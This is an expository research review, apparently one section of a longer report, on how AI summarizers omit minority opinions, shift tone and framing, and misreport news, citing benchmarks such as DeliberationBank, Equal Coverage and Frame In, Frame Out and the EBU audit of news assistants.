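All these results depend on someone's judgment, and people don't always agree on what a sentence implies. Belem and colleagues had 129 people compare pairs of texts for certainty. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Peters and Chin-Yee's coders, who looked for grammatical features such as tense, reached 0.79 to 0.95 on a similar scale. Raters agree much more about grammatical features than about how confident a text sounds, even though confidence is often closer to what matters to a reader.

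A model judge can match or beat an individual rater. Belem and colleagues found that the scores from their judge, GPT-5.4 mini, had a correlation of 0.47 with the raters' average opinion, compared with 0.34 for a typical rater. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for one person, but unreliable on any single pair of texts. It is more useful for comparing models over hundreds of pairs, where random mistakes tend to cancel out.

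Singha Roy and colleagues had two people score 73 conclusions for smoothing. The two gave identical scores 58% of the time, and the model judge matched one of them 56% of the time. Nearly all the disagreements were by a single point, but one point can decide whether a conclusion counts as misleading. Of the conclusions that the judge scored 3 or more, the same person agreed on only 62%. The percentages in the table of seven systems may therefore be too high, although the gap between 27% and 93% is too wide for borderline cases to explain.

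Small specialized detectors seem to be less reliable. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), written partly by Vectara researchers, covers models that work from supplied documents (the "RAG" of its title) and describes the limits of the detector behind the company's original ranking. According to the paper's conference poster, *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), such detectors struggle with a difficult set of human-labeled summaries. The paper's alternative, FaithJudge, shows a large model several human-labeled summaries of an article before the model scores a new summary of it. FaithJudge agrees with people much more often, but it can't be used on breaking news because it needs summaries that people have already labeled. Vectara still used a version of its detector for the November 2025 ranking, so a gap of a point or two between models there may mean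 nothing.

Model judges may also favor writing like their own, so Liu and colleagues excluded each model's judgments of its own summaries. The remaining judges chose the human summaries in 70% to 95% of comparisons, even more often than the crowd workers had.

### Perfect scores for misleading summaries

Even with a better judge, the formula would not penalize omissions. A text can mislead by leaving things out, as the first two Mill Street summaries do, even when the source supports every claim in it.

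Checking a text claim by claim can also miss errors in how the claims are combined. One report in Singha Roy and colleagues' study stated that three techniques, used together, would keep very large AI models from slowing down. The cited papers showed that each technique could save computing in some settings, but none reported a test of all three together. A judge that checks the techniques one by one will find support for each. A summary of the Mill Street thread would contain a similar error if it stated that takings rose because the cars had gone. The café owner reported the rise and the trial but did not say that one caused the other.

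A faithful summary also can't correct a carelessly written source. *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of scientific papers for testing summarizers, compares machine learning abstracts from before and after language models became widely used. Hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, which is consistent with researchers using models to write. If a model removes "may" from an abstract before publication, a later summary can repeat the stronger claim and still be scored as fully faithful.

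## Laboratory tests of what summaries leave out

Faithfulness scores don't detect omissions, so researchers need another way to measure them. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) uses an invented debate about office spending to show that general scores of similarity between a summary and its source are a poor substitute. One speaker wants more money for doughnuts, another calls this a waste, and a third prefers pastries. The researchers scored summaries of the debate with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in two texts. A faithful summary scored 0.79. Leaving out the third speaker lowered the score only to 0.71, and swapping the first two speakers' opinions lowered it to 0.72. A legitimate paraphrase scored just 0.62, so the measure penalized rewording more than omitting a speaker or swapping speakers' opinions.

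Measuring coverage avoids this problem, but researchers also need a standard for how much space each view deserves, which is harder to agree on.

### Four sentences for a hundred comments

Suppose 100 people comment on a proposal, of whom 60 hold view A, 25 hold B, 10 hold C and 5 hold D, and the summary has room for four sentences. The simplest solution is to give each view one sentence. This includes every view, but it gives D's 5 supporters as much space as A's 60, so a reader who judges support by space will wrongly think the four views are equally popular.

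Another solution is to allot sentences the way many countries allot seats in parliament. The D'Hondt rule divides each group's size by 1, 2, 3 and so on, then allots the summary's sentences to the groups with the highest results, one sentence per result.

| View | Divided by 1 | Divided by 2 | Divided by 3 | Divided by 4 | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **60** | **30** | **20** | 15 | 3 |
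| B | **25** | 12.5 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0 |

View A gets three sentences and view B gets one. Views C and D are left out, although 15 of the 100 commenters hold them. Under this rule, D would be guaranteed a mention only in a summary of 20 sentences.

Neither result is neutral, because one sentence per view gives equal weight to the four views, while D'Hondt gives equal weight to the hundred commenters. Both also depend on someone deciding what counts as one view. If A's supporters give three different reasons, a system that counts each reason as a separate view will give A more space even though A has no more supporters.

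Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, offers a less rigid standard. *The Complexity of Justified Representation with Additive Utilities* (2026) describes the goal for committee elections and public budgets: a sufficiently cohesive group that makes up x% of the voters should have power over at least x% of the budget. If the budget is four sentences, each sentence takes up 25% of it. A is therefore entitled to two sentences and B to one, while C and D are too small to be guaranteed any. One sentence per view fails this test because it gives A too little. The D'Hondt result passes, but so does a summary with two sentences for A and one each for B and C. The rule only guarantees large groups a minimum, so somebody still has to decide how to use the fourth sentence.

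Researchers have begun to apply such rules to online discussion. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) uses them to choose which opinions to show, and adds a condition that the chosen opinions differ from one another, which the earlier rules do not require. *WARP* (2026), a paper on answering questions about what a community thinks, rejects proportionality altogether. Its instructions for a model judge define the fairer answer as the one with more distinct viewpoints, even if rare opinions get disproportionate space, so an answer with one sentence per view would easily win the comparison.

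An abstractive summary can convey the balance of opinion with phrases like "most commenters" and "a handful", even if it gives each opinion a sentence of the same length. This works only if the model counts correctly. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers told models to extract the frequency of each opinion before writing. Larger models then covered minority opinions better, but smaller ones often struggled with the counting.

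### Minority opinions in DeliberationBank

The largest of these tests, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), used real opinions. For its dataset, DeliberationBank, researchers recruited 300 people in the United States for each of ten questions, 3,000 in all, and asked them to write what they thought. Five questions had two opposing sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone. The other five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed the person's life.

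Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then produced 750 summaries of these opinions. A separate group of 4,500 people judged them. Each person wrote an opinion on the question, read a summary and rated it from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- representativeness, or how well it reflected the rater's own perspective
- informativeness, or how much useful information it gave
- neutrality, or how balanced it was
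- policy approval, or whether the rater would approve of policymakers using it.

The raters also compared each summary with another one on the same qualities.

The researchers used these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. On the original ten questions, its representativeness scores correlated at 0.47 with people's ratings. On two new questions, the correlation fell to 0.20 for representativeness and 0.05 for informativeness. The model is therefore close to useless as a general tool, though it is usable for the questions it was trained on.

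The researchers used this judge to score 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. Average scores ranged from 0.550 for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, to 0.622 for GPT-5 Mini. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, then leveled off at about 100 opinions.

To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two of the original questions, one about tariffs and one about AI in people's lives. They defined the minority in two ways. The first definition covered people who said their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The second covered the 10% of opinions that software identified as most unusual in meaning. For tariffs, the software selected these separately among supporters, opponents and the undecided, so it found people with unusual reasons rather than an unpopular position.

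| Question | Gap for people who felt they were in a minority | Gap for unusual opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | up to 0.08 | 0.03 |
| AI in people's lives | about 0.02 | 0.04 |

The researchers repeated the second test on all ten questions with 300 opinions each. On average, minority opinions scored 0.036 lower on representativeness than the others. When the researchers chose opinions at random instead, the gap was 0.001, so group size can't explain the difference.

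These gaps are consistent but small. Given how the researchers converted ratings to the judge's scale, a gap of 0.036 corresponds to about 0.3 of a point on the raters' five-point scale. It is also half the difference between the best and worst of the 18 models. Every model had an average gap between 0.031 and 0.040, which suggests that choosing a better model would not remove the gap.

The groups identified by the two definitions overlapped by less than 10%. One person felt alone in being unsure about tariffs but had written much the same as many others, while another, who used AI to help ferment kombucha, did not feel part of a minority. Only the second definition identifies opinions that are rare in the collection, and neither singles out people on the losing side of a vote.

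The trained judge used to measure the gaps may also score unusual opinions too low because it saw few like them in training. Choosing opinions at random doesn't rule this out. Comparing ratings of the same summaries from people with common and unusual views could test for it.

### Unequal coverage in reviews, posts and news

*Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces research on this problem to work by Shandilya and colleagues in 2018 on extractive summaries of social media posts. The standard was proportional representation, so a group that wrote 30% of the posts should supply 30% of the summary. Some researchers built this standard into the software's scoring of posts, while others grouped similar posts beforehand or adjusted the selection afterward.

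Proportional shares suit copied posts, but Li and colleagues argue that they work badly for abstractive summaries. Fifty hotel guests may all praise the view, and one sentence can cover them all. A proportional summary would have to repeat the praise. Their alternative, Equal Coverage, starts by splitting a summary into simple statements. A small model estimates whether each source document supports each statement. A document's coverage is the share of statements it supports, and a group's coverage is the average for its documents. The score is

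> Equal Coverage = average over groups of |group's coverage − coverage of all documents|

where 0 means that every group is equally well covered.

The two standards lead to opposite conclusions when applied to the hundred comments. The table assumes that commenters support only statements of their own view. The middle column shows how much of the summary would have to be reassigned from one view to another for each view's share of the summary to match its share of the commenters.

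| Summary | Mismatch with shares | Equal Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence per view | 35% | 0 |
| Three sentences repeating A's main point, one for B | 15% | 0.38 |
| Three reasons for A, each held by 20 people, one sentence for B | 15% | 0.125 |

Equal Coverage favors one sentence per view. Unlike the proportional standard, it can also distinguish between the last two summaries, and it gives the better score to the one that includes three different reasons.

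Li and colleagues asked people to judge 25 product-review summaries on which Equal Coverage and the proportional standard disagreed. The judgments matched Equal Coverage in 17 cases and the proportional standard in eight. This is modest support for Equal Coverage, and the test used only short reviews that were either positive or negative.

They then tested 13 models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, on five sets of reviews, tweets and news articles. No model covered the groups more evenly than randomly picked sentences did on any of the five sets. For product reviews, the models scored between 0.068 and 0.088, compared with 0.062 for random sentences, where a lower score means more even coverage. For news articles that supported or disputed a claim, the models scored between 0.112 and 0.142, compared with 0.018 for random sentences.

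The formula explains part of this seemingly damning result. A random sentence is usually supported only by the document it came from, so coverage is low for every group and differs little between them. A summary that no document supports would score 0, the best possible score. Equal Coverage is therefore useful only alongside a test of faithfulness.

A system can also be uneven in every summary without favoring the same side each time. A second measure, Coverage Parity, averages each group's surplus or shortfall over many summaries, so that opposite errors cancel out and any systematic tilt remains. All 13 models gave too much weight to negative product reviews. All of them also overrepresented left-leaning tweets, but most overrepresented right-leaning news articles, so a fixed political preference in the models can't explain both results.

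*Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) presents FairPO, a training method that can reduce the tilt. A model summarizes a set of documents, then summarizes it twice more, once without a few documents from the most overrepresented group and once without a few from the most underrepresented group. FairPO scores all three summaries for Equal Coverage and trains the model to prefer the most even one to the least even one. It gives extra weight to examples that would correct the model's overall tilt.

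| Model | Reduction in unevenness within summaries: prompt | FairPO | Reduction in overall tilt: prompt | FairPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 12% | 39% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 9% | 21% | 44% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6% | 19% | 52% | 66% |

The percentages are calculated from average scores on reviews and two sets of tweets. FairPO removed most of the systematic tilt but at most about a fifth of the unevenness within single summaries. The second result matters more to someone reading one summary of a thread. In ratings by a language model, prompting for fairness also made Llama's and Gemma's summaries markedly less fluent, relevant and accurate, while FairPO did not. All three models tested are small and date from 2024, so FairPO's effect on today's leading models is unknown.

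### What decides which points survive

Position in the input is the easiest cause to test, because researchers can reorder the same texts. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, used 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supportive of abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a neutral overview of each set for each of the six possible article orders. The overviews were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, by 0.02 to 0.04 on BERTScore. Shared wording and factual consistency did not differ significantly by position. The effect is small, and someone reading a single overview may not notice it.

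Effects were larger in long debates. Cunningham and colleagues had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches, then tested how much of each speech another model could reconstruct from the summary. Two Claude models represented early speakers best. Two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favored the last speakers and often left out those in the middle altogether. GPT-5 showed the weakest effect.

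Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on this pattern. The order effect shrank in all five models when they first summarized each speech separately under fixed headings, such as position and proposal, and then combined the results by theme. However, the Claude models and GPT-5 also represented the opening speakers less well than before.

Position may matter less as models improve. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions whose answer was in one of 20 documents, and varied that document's position. In English, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for a very small model and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. It was smaller still for models that reasoned at length before answering. But finding one relevant document is easier than representing 20 relevant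 ones fairly. The DeliberationBank researchers found no consistent order effect for two models that summarized up to 1,000 short comments, so position bias may be partly due to the length of speeches.

Language models can miss some of the points in a long argument. *ARGCMV* (Gurjar, Goyal and Chandrasekharan, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to extract the key points from debates on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Two of the researchers checked about 130 arguments. One found that the model had missed at least one point in 15.7% of them, and the other in 17.1%, mostly in long arguments with several points. The two often disagreed about which arguments had lost a point, so identifying every point isn't easy for people either.

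Views that are repeated often are more likely to appear in a summary. In the Equal Coverage tests, most models gave the dominant sentiment in a set of product reviews more weight than its share of the reviews justified. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) proposes correcting this at the sampling step by sorting the opinions by type and giving the model a balanced selection.

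Popularity also affects summaries mainly through which posts are sampled. Most of these experiments gave the model every comment, but a product that draws on popular posts drops the unpopular ones before the model runs. The experiments therefore probably understate how much products leave out when they use only a small share of the posts, as Weibo's hashtag summaries do.

The evidence on fluency is indirect. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), models read people's written complaints and decided what compensation they should receive. The models gave slightly more generous remedies when complaints were written in the style of older, college-educated or better-off people. A model that responds to style might also give polished comments more space in a summary, but the experiment didn't test that. In the parliamentary debates, speakers of less widely used languages fared worse even when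 the models worked from official English translations. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that the translations had lost information.

Beyond these surface features, models also seem to prioritize similar information. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models summarize medical abstracts, meeting transcripts and parts of scientific papers in 200 words, then in 100, 50, 20 and 10. The researchers tracked which questions a reader could still answer as the summaries shrank. Each model's choices were very similar from run to run and largely matched those of other companies' models. How often a topic came up across the documents did not predict whether it stayed in the shorter summaries.

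The models' choices matched experts' priorities poorly, with an average correlation of 0.24 between what a model kept and what experts rated as important. Physicians rated the statistical results of a clinical trial 5 out of 5 for importance, while the models' choices implied a rating of 2.5. Astrophysicists rated a study's broader context 2.4, while the models' choices implied 4.6. Asking a model to rate importance is not a reliable check, because its ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with its own summaries. The models date from 2024 or earlier. If newer ones also make similar choices to each other, switching to another company's summarizer may not bring back a missing point.

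### Useful pruning or bias

But a summary is supposed to leave things out. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes online consultations with so many overlapping proposals that participants can't find the ones that interest them and officials struggle to evaluate the results. A summary that kept everything would recreate the problem. Policymakers lose little if a summary omits that someone uses AI to ferment kombucha, so some of the gap in DeliberationBank probably comes from useful omissions.

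The reply is less convincing when it treats rare points as weak ones. The number of people who hold a view is useful to know, but it doesn't measure how good their reasons are. The objection about the wheelchair user on Mill Street was a minority view but a serious one, and a lone commenter may be the only person who has noticed that a plan is illegal.

Experiments could separate the two explanations by changing one thing at a time. Useful pruning should not depend on features unrelated to a comment's merit. Ma's experiment isolated one such feature by shuffling the articles, and the same article gained or lost weight with its position alone. The parliamentary study is harder to interpret because it used the real speaking order, and debates in the European Parliament often open with the member responsible for a report, who may deserve more space. Researchers could test fluency the way Ma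 tested position, by rewriting a comment in rougher prose with the same content and checking whether it disappears from the summary.

The space a summary gives a view should also depend on things that do matter, such as how many people hold it. Researchers could raise the number of people who hold view D from five to 25 and check whether it gains a sentence. They could also ask people who know the subject to rate the importance of every point before seeing any summary. If the summarizer mostly dropped points the raters considered minor, regardless of who made them, that would be good evidence of pruning. But the raters would need to agree with each other, and in the salience study the average correlation between astrophysicists' ratings was only 0.16.

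Cunningham and colleagues found that the Claude models' summaries retained more of what left-of-centre members said than of what other members said, after allowing for speaking order. The difference lay mainly in omission rather than misrepresentation. It could reflect political bias, or left-of-centre members may have made more specific proposals, which are easier to summarize. In a laboratory test, swapping the party names on the same speeches would show whether the label matters, and comparing equally specific speeches from different parties would show whether specificity explains the difference.

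## Laboratory tests of changes in tone and framing

A summary can keep every fact and viewpoint and still change what readers take from a text. Here are two summaries of comments on the Mill Street plan:

> A café's takings rose during last summer's trial, but two commenters warn that disabled customers will struggle to reach the pharmacy.

> Two commenters warn that disabled customers will struggle to reach the pharmacy, but a café's takings rose during last summer's trial.

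Two summaries can make the same claims in the same words and still differ in tone. When "but" joins two claims, it gives more weight to the second, so one order can read as a warning and the other as reassurance. Tests of faithfulness and coverage would score both summaries equally.

### Counting the changes

Researchers usually measure a change in framing by labeling the source and the summary separately, then counting how often the labels differ. The labels might be positive, neutral and negative, or left, center and right.

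> framing change = summaries whose label differs from their source's ÷ all summaries

Counting each kind of change in tone from source to summary, such as neutral to negative, shows more than comparing average tone does. If 15 of 100 summaries are more positive than their sources and 15 are more negative, the average may stay the same even though 30 summaries differ in tone from their sources.

These results depend on the accuracy of the labels. In *P^3SUM*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to label the politics of 500 news articles and of summaries by six systems. More than half of the summaries had a different label from their article. But human-written summaries in two standard datasets changed labels just as often, 57% of the time in one and 61% in the other. The second dataset, XSum, pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and 38% of those summaries appeared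 to switch from left to right. BBC writers are unlikely to have reversed the politics of more than a third of their stories, so the classifier is probably unreliable on single sentences.

### Frame In, Frame Out

In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2026) ask the simpler question of whether a summary contains any framing at all. They count a summary as framed if it presents the article through a recognizable interpretation, for example by assigning blame, using judgmental words or emphasizing some facts over others.

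One example concerns a study that found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. The human-written summary reports the finding, attributes it to the study and counts as not framed. A system's summary, which counts as framed, begins "South Africa has been hit by a growing scandal". It also leaves out the species and refers to meat products that "contain animals", so the example doesn't isolate framing.

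The benchmark covers 15,499 XSum summaries by 27 systems. Three OpenAI models labeled each summary by majority vote. A specialist in framing analysis also labeled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert about uncertain cases. Agreement between the majority labels and the expert labels was 0.616, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This figure doesn't measure how often two experts working separately would agree, which would be useful to know because the label is so subjective.

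Pastorino and Moosavi used the expert labels to correct the jury's counts. The experts found framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the jury had called framed, and in 16.3% of those it had called not framed. The corrected rate is therefore

> framing rate = 0.778 × share the jury called framed + 0.163 × share it called not framed

The correction shrinks differences between systems. If the jury labels 60 of 100 summaries as framed, the corrected rate is about 53%, while 24 of 100 becomes about 31%. The correction also assumes that the jury makes the same mistakes on every kind of text. All 320 expert-labeled summaries came from models, so nobody checked this assumption for the human-written summaries that serve as the baseline.

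By this measure, larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA often framed the news more than the BBC's writers did. Small models such as BART often framed it less, though perhaps only because their summaries were too poor to convey an interpretation. Within the same family, however, larger models tended to frame slightly less, and training seems to matter more than size. Models with extra training on XSum had framing rates about 8 to 19 percentage points lower than their counterparts without it, so they may have learned the BBC's plainer style. Framed summaries also tended to be longer, but the correlation was weak (0.19).

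Framing was most common in political news, where the rate was about 53% for human summaries and higher for nearly all the larger models. The human rate was lowest for health and science, at 31%, and many of the larger models exceeded that too.

A system can have a high framing rate without consistently slanting in one direction. One summary might call car-free Saturdays a victory for families and another might call them a blow to disabled residents, and both would count as framed. Framing also doesn't imply error. A summary can invent a detail, such as "The trial lasted six weeks", without framing the story, and a summary that says "scandal" because the article did is framed but faithful. The benchmark can show that a system frames more often than BBC writers do, but not whether the system added the frame in any particular summary. The systems tested are also old, with GPT-4 among the newest.

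### Interviews and product reviews

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), Alessa, Somane and colleagues directly compared summaries with their sources, which were 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o mini labeled every source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. "Framing" here therefore means overall tone, which is narrower than the interpretations Pastorino and Moosavi looked for.

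The researchers also measured primacy, the tendency to favor the beginning of a text. They divided each source into thirds and calculated how similar in meaning the summary was to each third. A summary counted as favoring the beginning if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05.

| Model | Changed tone: interviews | Changed tone: reviews | Favored beginning: interviews | Favored beginning: reviews |
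|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.8% | 16.0% | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.1% | 14.9% | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 26.2% | 34.5% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 45.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.9% | 26.5% | 17.6% | 23.7% |

The first four models appeared in an early version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, and the researchers added the last two after a peer reviewer asked about them. Adding them raised the average rate of changed tone from 21.9% to 26.4%.

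The first four models rarely reversed positive and negative tone, doing so in less than 1% of interviews and no more than 4% of reviews. Most changes were to or from neutral. In interviews, 9% to 13% of summaries went from negative to neutral, and 7% to 9% went from neutral to negative. In reviews, the models mostly toned down praise. Phi-3 Mini turned 21% of the reviews from positive to neutral, which accounts for most of its unusually high score.

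Some of these changes may be labeling errors. When the researchers compared GPT-4o mini's labels with the star ratings of 500 Amazon reviews, 92% matched. If the model made mistakes independently on a review and its summary, at least one of the two labels would be wrong in about 15% of pairs, which is roughly the rate of change measured for three of the models. The true effect is probably smaller, because a confusing review is likely to have a confusing summary, and some people's stars don't match what they write. Still, it would help to know how often the label changes when a person carefully paraphrases a review. Labeling errors are much less likely to explain the gap between Phi-3 Mini and the Llama models, since GPT-4o mini labeled the summaries from all of them.

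Even when a summary really does change the sentiment label, the change may not be a fault. In one example, a buyer likes a tablet's apps and wallpaper but dislikes its storage, speakers and battery, and decides to return it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary mentions the good points, lists several of the bad ones and ends with the return. The judge labeled the review neutral and the summary negative. The summary omits that the buyer enjoyed the tablet "most of the time", but someone deciding whether to buy one could reasonably prefer the clearer verdict.

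The primacy measure is weaker because it leaves out the last third of the text and its threshold of 0.05 is a rule of thumb. When the researchers told their reviewers that all parts of an interview are equally valid, the reviewer who oversaw the process objected that "if this were true, there would be no point in summarization."

### Attempts to correct the changes

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 remedies, some of them aimed at a separate problem with checking news. The table shows how five of the 18 remedies affected Llama 3 8B's summaries of product reviews.

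| Remedy | Changed tone | Favored beginning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Summarize each third separately, at equal length | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Adjust the randomness of word choice during writing | 13.8% | 15.5% |
| Shuffle the sentences first | 21.2% | 11.5% |
| Make negative words less likely | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| Tell the model to be unbiased and preserve the tone | 15.2% | 22.9% |

The most effective remedy for tone improved the result by only 0.9 percentage points, or nine reviews in a thousand, which may be chance. All five remedies worsened the score for favoring the beginning. Summarizing each third separately doubled that score, even though it guarantees the middle as much space as the beginning. The score may therefore not measure what it is supposed to, which makes it poor evidence against that remedy.

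### The experiment on buyers

The early version of the paper assumed that a changed tone would affect people's decisions. After a reviewer pointed this out, the researchers tested it in an experiment. They showed 70 people either original reviews or generated summaries of reviews for products such as headsets and radios, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review. Alessa and colleagues told the reviewers that people were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

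The published abstract describes people as "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which is a relative increase of about 62%.

This doesn't show that summaries usually raise sales by that much, because the researchers deliberately chose cases in which a neutral or negative review had become a positive summary. The four original models made that change when summarizing only about 4% of reviews. The experiment also had no group that read summaries with an unchanged tone, so some of the effect may come from summaries being shorter and tidier than reviews. It gives good evidence that a badly altered summary can change what people say they would buy, but little about the effect of ordinary summaries.

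Summaries that combine many reviews may inflate praise more often than summaries of single reviews, in which Alessa and colleagues' models more often toned praise down. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared TripAdvisor's generated summaries of 905 hotels with 96,630 guest reviews. On a scale from −1 to 1, the summaries averaged 0.94 for positive tone and the reviews 0.71. The gap tended to be larger for hotels with low ratings or few reviews, where a warning would be most useful. The exact size of the gap is doubtful because the scoring tool adds up the emotional words in a text, so a summary that strings together many mild compliments can score close to the maximum. Still, the finding is consistent with the positive slant other researchers found in Weibo's hashtag summaries.

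### Newer models

Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 27B, both from 2025, changed the tone of interviews far more often than the older models did. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that the problem has faded.

*Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (Liu, 2026) tested more recent models on rewriting instead of summarizing. A model first added framing to 60 news articles without changing the facts, by using loaded words, changing the grammatical subjects of sentences, or moving information up or down the article. It applied each method at three strengths, producing 540 altered articles. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-Plus and Kimi-K2.6 then had to identify the framing in each article and rewrite it with as little framing as possible.

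The rewrites preserved the facts fairly well, scoring about 0.84 out of 1, but they reversed only 4% to 7% of the framing edits. Even when a model had correctly identified the type and direction of the framing, it reversed only 7%. Models had the most difficulty restoring the order of information, reversing at most 4% of those edits.

These figures are low partly because the test was strict. The models never saw the original article, and a story can be ordered fairly in several ways, so a rewrite might be balanced without matching the original. The results still give reason to doubt that asking a model for a neutral version will remove a slant. False alarms were also common. Kimi found framing in 75% of the unaltered articles.

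Whether models make text more or less emotional also depends on the task. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models that revised people's essays added both positive and negative emotional words. In *CLEAR* (2025), Llama 3.1 tended to make written arguments more neutral when asked to improve them. A test of essay editing is therefore a poor guide to how a summarizer will treat an angry comment.

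### Whether a neutral summary exists

All these tests need something to compare a summary with. Alessa and colleagues used the source text, so they counted any change of tone as a fault. That makes sense for a product review, since the reader wants the reviewer's verdict. It makes less sense for a slanted news article, because a summary that removed the slant would score worse than one that repeated it.

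Liu, Feng and colleagues would count that removal as a fault too. They argue that a summary should preserve the author's perspective, and they built a summarizer that repeatedly checks the summary's political label as it writes. Even so, its summaries matched the article's label only about 55% of the time.

Human summaries offer another standard of comparison, and a reviewer criticized Alessa and colleagues' study for lacking them. The researchers replied that companies use models at a scale where human summarizers are infeasible, so what matters is whether the models' biases are acceptable. That is a fair basis for deciding whether to launch a product, but without human summaries, nobody can tell how much of the change comes from the model and how much from shortening the text. *Frame In, Frame Out* found framing in about half of the human summaries on politics, so comparing a model with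 people can show whether it frames more than they do, but not how much framing is right.

A third possibility is to aim for the political middle. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) object that moderate views are also a political position, and that declining to take a side can favor the stronger one. But a system can still be more or less neutral, so they don't conclude that developers should give up. Their suggestions include presenting every reasonable view, though this requires someone to decide what is reasonable and can create false balance, and labeling biased answers as biased. A summary could apply the second suggestion by describing an article as "an opinion piece by an opponent of the plan" and then reporting its argument at full strength.

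Whether summaries should tone down emotional language matters most for anger, which browser summaries softened in 56% of the articles that expressed it, according to Xia and colleagues. They note that negative news harms people's well-being and drives some away from news, so a calmer version could keep them informed. But emotional language can convey urgency and make a journalist's bias easier to see.

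A summary can often avoid this choice by attributing the emotion. "The pharmacist is furious that the council did not consult him" is a calm sentence that still conveys how he feels. "The pharmacist raised concerns about consultation" is just as calm but leaves out his anger. A label for overall tone might not distinguish between the two, so tests should also check whether a reader could tell from the summary who was angry and why.

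Removing angry words may also leave the slant in place. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that rewriting partisan news made readers on the other side more receptive only when the rewrite addressed the ideological framing, not when it merely softened the language. The models also overestimated how well their rewrites would work. A summarizer that only softens the language could therefore make the slant harder to notice without reducing it.

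## Audits of news summaries in products people use

Unlike most laboratory tests, an audit covers the whole product, including its search engine, its hidden instructions and the way it shows its sources. Four large audits from 2025 and 2026 produced very different figures. Journalists found a serious problem in 45% of assistants' answers about the news, while a model judge found that only 2.5% of the sentences in browser summaries contradicted the article. Most of the gap arises because the teams gave the products different tasks and counted different things as failures.

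### Journalists' ratings of four assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in 2025. It reports an audit by 22 public broadcasters, including the BBC, in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The questions came from their audiences' searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

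A total of 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. Each whole answer counted as one unit. An accuracy problem was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader.

| Significant problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any of those below | 45% |
| Sourcing, such as a link that doesn't back the claim, or no link | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
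| Missing context | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% |
| Opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster | 6% of answers that referred to its content |

When minor problems count too, the first figure rises to 81%.

Some of the errors were blatant. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. Others would be hard to notice without reading the source. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024. The source had recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those.

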